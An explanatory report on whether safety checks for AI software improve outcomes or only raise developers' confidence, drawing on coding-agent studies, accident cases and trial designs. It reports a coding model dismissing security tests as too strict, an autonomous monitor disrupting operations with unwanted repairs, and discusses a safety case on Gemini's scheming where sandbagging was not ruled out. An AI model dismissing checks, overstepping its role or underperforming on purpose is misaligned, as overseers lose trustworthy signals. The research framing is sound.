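Tests that the model writes itself are less reliable. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 rebuilt part of a Java program that imported data from uploaded files. It wrote its own checks, 33 by the end, and found and fixed a fault in how the code handled corrupt files. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden tests of whether it worked, but failed all four security tests. It read the files in a way that let an attacker create harmful objects inside the program. Kimi K3's own tests had improved the code, but only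 in the respects those tests covered. In other tasks, when its tests did reveal a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict.

Human reviewers bring knowledge of what the system is for, including the unstated policies that agents miss. But their detection rates in the earlier code review experiment can't be compared with the agents' rates, because the code and the flaws were different. The volume of code is also a problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly changes grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At an illustrative 200 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 75 hours. If nobody can read all the code, the people responsible for it have to rely on other checks.

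### A healthcare platform built by AI agents

Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling and payroll and supported note-taking. Reading the code was never a realistic option for her. The researchers interviewed her in June and August 2026 and examined six months of project records.

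One agent wrote the code. After the project's tests passed, a second agent reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried the new version on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies for independent advice. The agents had no access to the practice's live data. The writing and reviewing agents were all Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots.

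Her best safeguard against useless tests was to check the tests themselves. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had failures recreated on purpose, much as researchers had planted flaws for human code reviewers, and confirmed that the corresponding tests detected these seeded faults. Catching a seeded fault shows that a test can detect at least one version of the problem, which a long record of passes doesn't show.

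The researchers also compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns that the operator had not used when developing them. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This figure measures only whether a check exists for each problem, which is the first step in preventing harm. The models may also have learned the lists in training, because all four are public.

Several checks gave false reassurance. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. The operator could easily see whether a page on the platform worked, but she relied on the software's reports for backups and audits.

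Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. Suppose a system has 50 checks, of which 38 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run. The reported pass rate would be 95% (38 of 40), although only 76% of all the checks passed. If the two failing checks also stopped running, the reported rate would rise to 100%.

Missing results can affect research on security reminders in the same way. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of *BaxBench*, each with 28 applications. Attacks succeeded against 22 of 68 applications (32%) without a reminder and 9 of 59 (15%) with a reminder that named the possible vulnerabilities. These totals exclude applications whose security tests did not all finish, which were 16 of 84 without the reminder and 25 of 84 with it. If all the missing applications were insecure, the rates would be 45% without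 the reminder and 40% with it. The reminder probably still helped, but perhaps by much less than the first comparison suggests.

The most serious incident on the healthcare platform came from a monitor that could act on its own findings. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. This is the harm that b measures, in which a review spoils something that was right. If the monitor had only been able to alert the operator, she could have dismissed the false alarm.

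## How checks change developers' confidence

Developers usually become more confident that a system is safe when it passes its checks. But unless they have measured how often those checks miss defects, they can only guess how much more confident they should be.

### How far a pass should move belief

Take the company that makes 200 launches a year, 20 of which carry a serious defect. With the rates assumed for the four factors, its procedure stops 2.1 of the 20, or 10.5%. Suppose for now that it never holds up a sound launch. The launches that pass then consist of 180 sound ones and 17.9 defective ones, so the probability that a launch has a serious defect, given that it passed, is:

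17.9 / (180 + 17.9) = 9.0%

The probability of a defect was 10% before the check, so a manager who hears that the launch passed learns very little. If a better procedure stopped 80% of the defects, only 4 of the 20 defective launches would pass, and the probability that a launch that passed is defective would fall to 4/184, or about 2.2%.

More generally, let p be the share of launches with a serious defect and s the share of those defects that the procedure stops. The probability of a defect after a pass is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). With p at 10%, this gives:

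| Share of serious defects stopped | Probability of a serious defect after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10.5% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A completed form might raise a manager's confidence that a system has no serious defects from 90% to 97%. That increase would be justified if the procedure stopped about 72% of serious defects. If it stopped 10.5%, her confidence should rise only to 91%.

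False alarms make a pass even less informative. At the rate assumed earlier, they delay about 6 launches that have no defect, so a launch that passes has a 9.3% probability of having one.

What the manager knows about the check also matters. The company in the example approves some launches despite a finding, so approval is weaker evidence than a clean report. If she knows the checks found nothing, and there are no false alarms, she can put the probability at 17/197, or 8.6%.

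### What misplaced confidence can cost

Overconfidence does harm if it leads people to drop other precautions. Suppose a serious defect does 100 units of harm, close monitoring after release would cut this to 40, and monitoring costs 3 units per launch. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of a defect is above 5%.

With no check, the company monitors every launch, and its expected cost is 10% of 40, plus 3, or 7 units. It then adds the check that stops 10.5% of defects. When a launch passes, the manager believes the probability of a defect is 3% and cancels the monitoring. The true probability is 9%, so the expected cost rises to 9 units. The company and its users are worse off than with no check, even though the check stops some defects.

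With the check that stops 80% of defects, she would be right to cancel the monitoring, and the expected cost would be only 2.2 units. (None of these totals includes the cost of the check.)

### Developers who felt faster

Few studies have directly measured how a check changes AI developers' beliefs. Two experiments on AI programming tools offer indirect evidence because they compared people's beliefs about their work with researchers' measurements of it. Neither experiment tested a checklist or any other safety check.

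The first study comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools.

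For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average forecast was 76 minutes with AI. After the study, the developers estimated that it had taken 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes, with a 95% interval from 102 to 139.

The developers had timed the tasks themselves, so they had the data that contradicted their impression. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they never saw the difference directly. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times), but they were wrong about the effect of the tool. A developer who uses a checklist is in a similar position, since she never sees the same launch without it.

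Experts' forecasts were even further off than the developers'. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists expected AI to cut completion time by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

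METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025. Developers who say today that AI makes them faster may therefore be right, but the experiment can't show whether they are right about how much.

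Developers' estimates of their own gains from AI are large. In a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents' answers to different questions were moderately consistent, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

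METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they learned from the first experiment to distrust their impressions, but they may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If METR's favoured explanation is right, showing developers how wrong they were last time could help them judge their own checks better.

### Programmers who felt secure

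The second experiment is more directly about safety. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, a series of security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an AI assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the internet.

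| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add an entry to a database | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Format a number in C | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

(The counts come from the published percentages. A solution could be secure without working correctly.)

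On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People with the assistant who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. On the file task, they rated its ability to write secure code 4.0 on average, while those with secure solutions rated it 1.5.

One participant's method shows how a check can add to this confidence. The assistant produced working but insecure code for signing messages. The participant fixed a missing import, wrote tests to see whether the code signed messages correctly, and submitted it once it passed. The tests were sensible, but they did not check whether the code was secure.

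The security finding is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds and for the number of comparisons, the assistant made no significant difference on any single task, and the combined result was borderline (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect, with only 10% more security bugs among people who wrote C code with an assistant. Codex is also far behind the models that developers use now, so the experiment is weak evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is today.

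Together, the two experiments give good reason to doubt people's reports that a tool or procedure improved their work. The same doubt applies when code reviewers say a checklist helped them, or when intensive care staff rate their unit's safety climate more highly. But the experiments don't show that checks make developers overconfident, because people may trust a fluent assistant for reasons that don't apply to a form.

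### Checks that could not have found the problem

Accident investigations provide more direct evidence about safety checks. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied activities that reassured people before an accident but revealed little about the danger. They call this probative blindness and define it as confidence in safety "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems".

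An activity counts as an example only if someone carried it out, people expected it to provide new information about safety, and it left the organisation's beliefs about safety unchanged. Confidence doesn't have to rise, as long as it stays high when a working check would have lowered it. A good test of a safe system may also leave beliefs unchanged, so Rae and Alexander looked only at activities connected with a known cause of an accident.

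The clearest example is the Boeing 787. In January 2013, batteries failed on two of the aircraft, and one caught fire. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show either defect, and they found many defects when they took batteries apart. In the formula, s was zero for these defects, so a clean scan should not have changed anyone's confidence in a battery.

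GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from the one such test it documented that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. This false conclusion influenced the design of the battery's enclosure, which was another layer of protection. The company Thales relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis, Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of seeing even one by then would have been about 1 in 190,000.

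Four reviews sound much more convincing than one, even when the later reviewers just accept the first one's result. Suppose 10% of designs have a serious defect and each review independently catches half of those defects. A design that passes four reviews would then have a 0.7% chance of having a serious defect. If the later reviewers all accepted the first one's result, the chance would be 5.3%, the same as after a single review. AI companies face the same problem when a safety team, an executive and an outside adviser all read the same summary of the same tests.

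A check can also detect a problem without changing anyone's mind. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its crew tested the cement that sealed the well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe, knowing that a rise would mean a leak. The pressure rose in each of three tests. The crew decided that something else was causing the rise, then ran a different test on a smaller pipe and accepted the result as a pass, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high.

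Rae and Alexander call repeating a test until it gives a good result "double dipping". This is easy to do with AI models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose 10% of models are defective, and a defective model passes a test half the time while a sound one always passes. If the team has to accept the first result, a model that passes has a 5.3% chance of being defective. If the team may try up to three times and stops at the first pass, a defective model will get through 87.5% of the time, and the chance that a passing model is defective rises to 8.9%.

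Warnings can also weaken as they move up an organisation. In 2003, the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth after foam had hit its wing. While it was still in orbit, engineers had used a computer model to estimate the damage. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers thought it overestimated the damage and judged the risk acceptable. They were still unsure and asked for photographs, but nobody passed on the request. By the time their analysis reached the mission's managers, it had lost most of the uncertainty, and the managers took it as confirmation that the shuttle was safe.

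In one case, a check seems to have led officials to overlook a danger they already knew about. When the Australian government subsidised home insulation in 2009, industry representatives warned officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops and hired consultants. The resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil insulation.

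Rae and Alexander chose these disasters because they all have long official reports. They did not count how often similar checks had found a problem and prevented an accident, so the cases can't show how common probative blindness is. Their explanations for it are also only cautious hypotheses. The likely conditions for it include a strong belief that the system is already safe, a focus on compliance, and a schedule based on the assumption that the checks will find nothing. OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o update closely resemble the Boeing scans, since good scores could not have revealed the problem.

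### Safety work and the safety of work

Organisations may keep using such checks because the checks also serve other purposes. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose.

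The blog post *Smoke screen safety* criticises an account that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety proves it to outsiders, administrative safety sets rules and follows them, and physical safety changes the working environment. At an AI company, a published safety report would be demonstrated safety, a compulsory checklist would be administrative, and cutting off an agent's internet access would be physical. The post argues that none of the four is really safety, because it sees safety as helping people deal with risk.

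Some evidence supports the distinction. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work, and found physical changes hard to achieve within their organisations. They often could not say what a task was meant to accomplish. The study describes how safety staff spend their time, but it doesn't show that their work fails to prevent injuries. A task can be useful even if the person doing it can't explain why. Two of the same researchers later complained, in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2020), that their field was stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

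### Putting a number on confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually ends in a claim, such as that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, without stating how confident the developer is in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate that confidence for a small part of a safety case. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

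A team that is 95% confident in each of the seven steps of a safety argument may feel about 95% confident in the whole argument. If the steps are independent and all of them must hold, the team should be only about 70% confident (0.95⁷). A full safety case has many more steps, which would lower the figure further.

This figure is the probability that the argument holds, not that the system is safe, because a safe system can have a badly argued safety case. The figure also depends on the argument's structure. If two separate lines of evidence each support the conclusion, the argument can still hold when one of them fails.

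Estimating the input probabilities is the harder problem, because nobody can easily tell 99.3% confidence from 97%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose having several language models act as a panel of experts to make these estimates. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a misconception would make the same error. The researchers found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a safety case even when the resulting number was doubtful. They recommend that developers bring in outsiders whose job is to find flaws.

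### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. It presented tests in which Gemini showed neither to the necessary degree. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months.

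The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same reasoning used in the calculation for the 200 launches. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support to the claim that mattered, that it lacked them in actual use. For example, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming and had not made clear which tools it would have in use. The reviewers declined to publish numerical estimates because they considered them too subjective.

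They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth at all. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, an error in new software cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. (The second loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves had set as the threshold for severe harm, so the first is the better example.)

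If the argument from stealth fails, DeepMind's case depends on situational awareness alone. A reader who was 80% confident in each argument, and treated the two as independent, would have been 96% confident that at least one held. Without the argument from stealth, her confidence should fall to 80%, even if she has no new doubts about the other one.

The review shows that outsiders can find reasons for doubt within a few months, but not that Gemini was dangerous or that DeepMind changed its mind. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Their report came out in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model's documentation and too late to affect the original release. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to counter a developer's optimism but may produce too much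 doubt.

The economists and machine learning experts in METR's first experiment were also outsiders, and they were even more mistaken than the developers. They had a description of the study but no results. DeepMind's reviewers could examine its tests and reasoning, and this access probably mattered more than their independence.

### Why confidence can be worth having

A company needs some idea of how safe a system is to decide sensibly whether to release it. If a check catches 80% of serious defects, developers are right to be more confident in a system that passes, even though the system itself hasn't changed. They can stop testing it and spend the time on one that needs more attention. Too little confidence can also do harm by delaying an update that repairs a known fault.

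Rae and Alexander accept that organisations need to demonstrate safety to customers, regulators and their own managers. Trying to do so can also lead to real improvements. An engineer who tries to prove that a design meets its safety requirements may find that the requirements are ambiguous or that the design has a bug.

A written safety case also gives other people something to challenge. If DeepMind had not published its argument, its reviewers could not have pointed out that it left "severe harm" undefined. They praised DeepMind for publishing, but worried that public criticism might discourage other developers from doing the same. A company that kept its reasoning private would avoid such criticism and could look more trustworthy than one that published it.

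Checks may also spread knowledge within a team and make people more willing to speak up, as the designers of the AI fairness checklist hoped. But speaking up helps only if the concern reaches someone who can act on it. *Columbia*'s engineers asked for photographs of the shuttle's wing but did not get them.

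## How to measure effects on outcomes and on confidence separately

Researchers have mostly studied whether developers can use responsible AI tools, and seldom whether the tools change the systems they build. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined 37 publications on 27 such tools, including software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most evaluations assessed usability, meaning how easily the intended users could work with a tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as how far a tool can be shown to have caused a desired outcome in a given setting. Two of the four tried to study it, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops.

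In many evaluations, evaluators watched one person at a time try a tool on a public dataset. This can show whether a chart is confusing, but not whether the person's manager would let her act on it. Good usability can be misleading, because several of the tools were meant to disrupt the usual way of working, and a tool that fits in smoothly may not do that. Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety and read only public documents, so companies may have done better evaluations that they never published.

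Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found much the same gap in a newer and larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They read 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two ran controlled experiments. The review excluded ordinary software engineering, so it would not have counted the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues. Interviews are a good way to learn why a team ignored a checklist, but they can't establish what would have happened without it. Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly adopted checklists, toolkits and standard documentation over the same period. They call on researchers to stop cataloguing familiar problems and start testing remedies in the field.

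### What a study has to record

Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, which is a series of if-then statements about how a tool is supposed to achieve its purpose. In their example, a form for documenting datasets, the theory is that if a dataset's creators record its important features, and if developers read the record before they use the dataset, then developers will use the dataset only for suitable tasks. Researchers can test each statement separately. For a pre-deployment checklist, the statements are the four steps in the chain from coverage to action. If researchers measure only the final harm, they can't tell whether nobody carried out the checklist or nobody repaired the defects it found.

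*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials of how access to AI affects people's performance. Most of the advice also applies to trials of checklists. Researchers should register their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, choose one primary outcome, and have people grade the work without knowing which group it came from. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better research.

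The study also has to measure confidence and outcomes for the same launches, much as CHECKLIST-ICU surveyed staff and counted deaths in the same intensive care units. If a company surveys its staff one year and counts incidents the next, it can't tell whether the launches that people felt surest about were safer.

### Forecasts before and after a check

A company can measure confidence by asking the people responsible for a launch to write down the probability of a specific event before the check and again after it. It should be possible to tell later whether the event happened. For example, they could forecast whether auditors will find a serious defect within 90 days of release. Both forecasts should be about the released version, because otherwise the two numbers will describe different systems if the team fixes something in between. People should give their forecasts privately, and nobody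 should use them to decide on the launch, because a product manager who knows that a forecast of 10% could delay her product has a reason to write 3%.

After the 90 days, the company can score each forecast with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the auditors found a serious defect and 0 if they did not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

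A score of 0 is perfect and a score of 1 is the worst. Suppose a manager puts the probability of a serious defect at 10% before the check and 3% after it. If the auditors find nothing, her score improves from 0.01 to 0.0009. If they find a defect, it worsens from 0.81 to 0.94. The company can learn little about her judgement from one launch, so it averages her scores over many. Exaggerating doesn't help her, because if she believes the probability is 10%, she can expect her best average score by writing 10%.

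The average score can hide serious overconfidence when defects are uncommon. With the check that stops about a tenth of serious defects, 9% of the launches that pass still have one. If the auditors find them all, then over 100 such launches, a manager who always put the chance of a serious defect at 10% would score 0.082, and one who always put it at 3% would score 0.086. The second manager is badly overconfident, but the scores are close because both gave low probabilities for the 91 launches that had no defect.

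The company should therefore also compare the average forecast with the observed rate. An average forecast of 3% implies 3 defective launches in 100. If that forecast were right, the chance of 9 or more would be less than 1 in 200.

A comparison group without the check should make forecasts at the same two points, since people may grow more confident as a launch approaches even without the check. Only the difference between how much the two groups' forecasts change is evidence of the check's effect. Cancelled launches never get a score, so the company should report how many each group cancelled.

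### Seeded faults

Auditors will miss some defects too, so nobody knows how many a launch had. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the person who plants them knows how many there are. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the technique to Mills, who in 1972 had one member of a testing team plant errors in a program and another look for them.

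Suppose a company plants 20 faults and its check finds 8. The detection rate is 40%, although with so few faults the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 64%. If the same check also finds 10 real faults, the company can estimate how many real faults exist:

real faults = real faults found × faults planted / planted faults found = 10 × 20 / 8 = 25

About 15 real faults would then remain. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the condition for this estimate, which is that testers must be equally likely to find a planted fault and a real one. Even if they are, the interval for the detection rate implies a total between about 16 and 52. With 100 planted faults and 40 found, the range would narrow to between 20 and 33. (Neither range allows for luck in finding the real faults.)

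Planted faults also show how much to trust a search that finds no real faults. Suppose the team searches until it has found all 20 planted faults and finds no real ones. If there were one real fault, equally hard to find, the team would miss it only if it would have been the last of the 21 to be found, which has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%.

The equal-difficulty condition is hard to meet. According to Aurigemma and Panko, people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. The method has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain but poor estimates for hard ones. In one experiment they describe, 65 people inspected a spreadsheet with 15 planted errors. They found 37% of the errors on average, but the detection rate was 58% for a formula that left out a variable and 2% for a date problem. A researcher could have reported almost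 any detection rate between 2% and 58% by choosing which errors to plant.

If real faults are harder to find than planted ones, the estimate of undiscovered faults will be too low. In the example, a check that finds 40% of planted faults but only 20% of real ones has left 40 real faults undiscovered, rather than the estimated 15.

Aurigemma and Panko tested human inspectors and two programs that flag suspicious cells on spreadsheets with errors that students had made by accident. The inspectors did about as well as in earlier experiments with planted errors, but the programs were almost useless. In an earlier study, similar programs caught between 27% and 84% of planted errors. The comparison is rough because the studies used different programs and spreadsheets, but it suggests that planted errors can be especially misleading as a test of automatic checks.

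*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) takes a more favourable view of artificial faults. In mutation analysis, software makes every possible small change of certain kinds to a program, and researchers count how many the tests detect. Because people don't choose the faults, they can't favour easy ones. The paper argues that the number of undetected changes closely tracks the number of real defects left, partly because tests that catch simple faults are thought to catch complex ones too. This may hold for the ordinary code around an AI model, such as a content filter or the settings that limit what an agent can do. It is less convincing for the model's behaviour, which developers can't break down into single wrong symbols in a program.

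To test checks on behaviour, a developer could train a copy of the model to exceed its permissions in certain rare situations, then see whether reviewers notice during their usual review. It could also plant a wrong answer key in a test set or switch off a safety filter. Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults, as long as the reviewers don't remember them. Reviewers should also receive copies without planted faults, because otherwise a team that objected to everything would appear to have a detection rate of 100%.

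### Estimates without planted faults

If two reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so her 10 are probably about half of all the faults, for a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. This method, capture-recapture, comes from the study of animal populations. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that it requires a record of which faults both inspectors found, not only how many each found.

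If two reviewers share a blind spot, as two copies of the same AI model probably would, the estimate will be too low, because the overlap between their other findings makes them look thorough.

These methods all count faults, but one fault on a sign-in screen can affect more people than ten in an obscure menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use reports from people who try the product before its general release. They divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports, so 12 such defects in 400 reports give 3%. If many defects have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

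Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas seem to overstate this figure when they present it as an upper bound on the share of users who will meet an unknown defect. People who had no trouble don't file reports, so in the example 3% is the estimated chance that the next report describes something new. If the 400 reports came from 10,000 users, the chance that a given user meets a new defect is closer to 0.12%. The figure is also an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it equalled or exceeded the true value in 53% of the runs. They tested the method only on artificial data.

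A company also has to repeat the calculation after every repair. If all the testers get stuck at the sign-in screen, every report describes the same defect and the estimate is zero, although nobody has tried the rest of the product.

### Comparing teams with and without the check

The most reliable way to learn what a checklist adds is to assign it to projects at random, as the medical trials did with hospitals and intensive care units. The disadvantage is that some projects go without a check that managers may already believe in.

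A stepped-wedge design, which the Norwegian surgical trial used, makes this easier to accept because every team eventually gets the checklist. With 12 teams, the company could draw lots and have three start each quarter. The analysis has to compare teams in the same quarter. Suppose the company adopts a better model in the third quarter that halves the number of defects. Most launches with the checklist would come after that change, and most launches without it would come before, so if we ignored the quarter, we would wrongly credit the checklist with the model's improvement.

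If managers have already chosen which teams use the checklist, the company can still use difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of launches with a serious defect fell from 12% to 8% in teams that adopted the checklist, and from 11% to 9% in the others. The adopters improved by 4 points and the others by 2, so the estimated effect of the checklist is a 2-point reduction. This estimate is right only if the adopters would otherwise have improved as much as the others did. That is doubtful if managers gave the checklist to teams coming off a bad year, since those teams would probably have improved anyway.

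None of these comparisons shows why a checklist works. Teams that use one also stop for half an hour, meet and sign something, and these steps may affect confidence more than the checklist items do. A company could test this with a dummy checklist that has the same length, layout and signatures but asks about matters unrelated to safety, such as file names and formatting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a similar control for trials of AI tools, in which the comparison group gets the same interface with the AI features switched off.

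Invented results from a study with three groups show what the dummy adds:

| Group | Average forecast of a serious defect, before → after | Launches with a serious defect |
|---|---|---|
| No additional checklist | 10% → 10% | 10% |
| Dummy checklist | 10% → 6% | 10% |
| Real checklist | 10% → 5% | 8% |

In this case, the real checklist made launches safer, but its users became more confident than the improvement justified. Most of their extra confidence came from completing a form, since the dummy checklist had nearly the same effect on forecasts and none on defects.

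A company should add a dummy checklist to its existing safety checks and never use it to replace one. Staff should know that the company is comparing versions, but not which version is which. Experienced engineers may still guess. The company can make the dummy more convincing by including items about safety, but those items may help to find defects.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
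| Randomising projects or teams | Chance decides who gets the checklist | Some go without it |
| Stepped-wedge introduction | Every team gets it in the end | Easy to confuse with other changes over time |
| Difference-in-differences | Works after managers have chosen the teams | Assumes both groups would have changed equally |
| Dummy checklist | Separates the items from the ritual | Staff may recognise it, or it may help |

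### Why rare harms need proxies

Suppose serious harm follows 2% of launches and a checklist halves that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5% two-sided threshold for statistical significance, a company would need this many launches in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A company with 200 launches a year would need 23 years to fill both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, because early mistakes in a young field can mislead later researchers. That threshold would require about 3,900 launches per group, which would take the same company 39 years.

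Data from millions of conversations let the company measure each launch very precisely, but if it makes ten launches with the checklist and ten without, it still has only 20 launches from which to estimate the checklist's effect.

A company can instead measure a proxy, a more common event that should rise and fall with the harm. One possibility is serious defects that auditors find after release. If these fell from 10% of launches to 5%, about 430 launches per group would be enough to detect the change. If less serious defects fell from 40% to 20%, about 80 per group would be enough. Other proxies include the detection rate for planted faults and, for a chat model, the rate of misbehaviour in replayed conversations.

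Data that is easy to collect can be a poor proxy for the outcome of interest. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) notes that researchers who test machine learning systems in the field often choose outcomes that a digital platform already records. It recommends that they explain how those outcomes relate to people's welfare or collect better ones. User ratings, for example, would have been a poor proxy for the harm from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

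A company can check whether launches with worse results on a proxy later caused more incidents. This is useful but not conclusive, because improving a proxy that is linked to harm may not reduce the harm, as with the care practices in the Indian childbirth trial. The closer a proxy is to the harm itself, the less likely it is to mislead in this way.

### Contamination, reporting and gaming

Staff who learn a good question from a checklist will ask it on their next project, even if that project is in the comparison group. Suppose the checklist cuts the share of defective launches from 10% to 5%, but 30% of the launches in the comparison group also benefit from it. That group's rate will be 8.5%, and the checklist will appear to cut the rate by 3.5 percentage points instead of 5.

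Randomising whole teams reduces this contamination, particularly if teams don't share reviewers. But it also makes the study less precise, because a team's launches tend to resemble each other. With 20 launches per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the study would need about 4,500 launches per group instead of 2,300. The company should also record who used the checklist, but keep every launch in its assigned group for the main analysis. Dropping launches where a team skipped the checklist would risk the same bias as in the Norwegian surgical trial.

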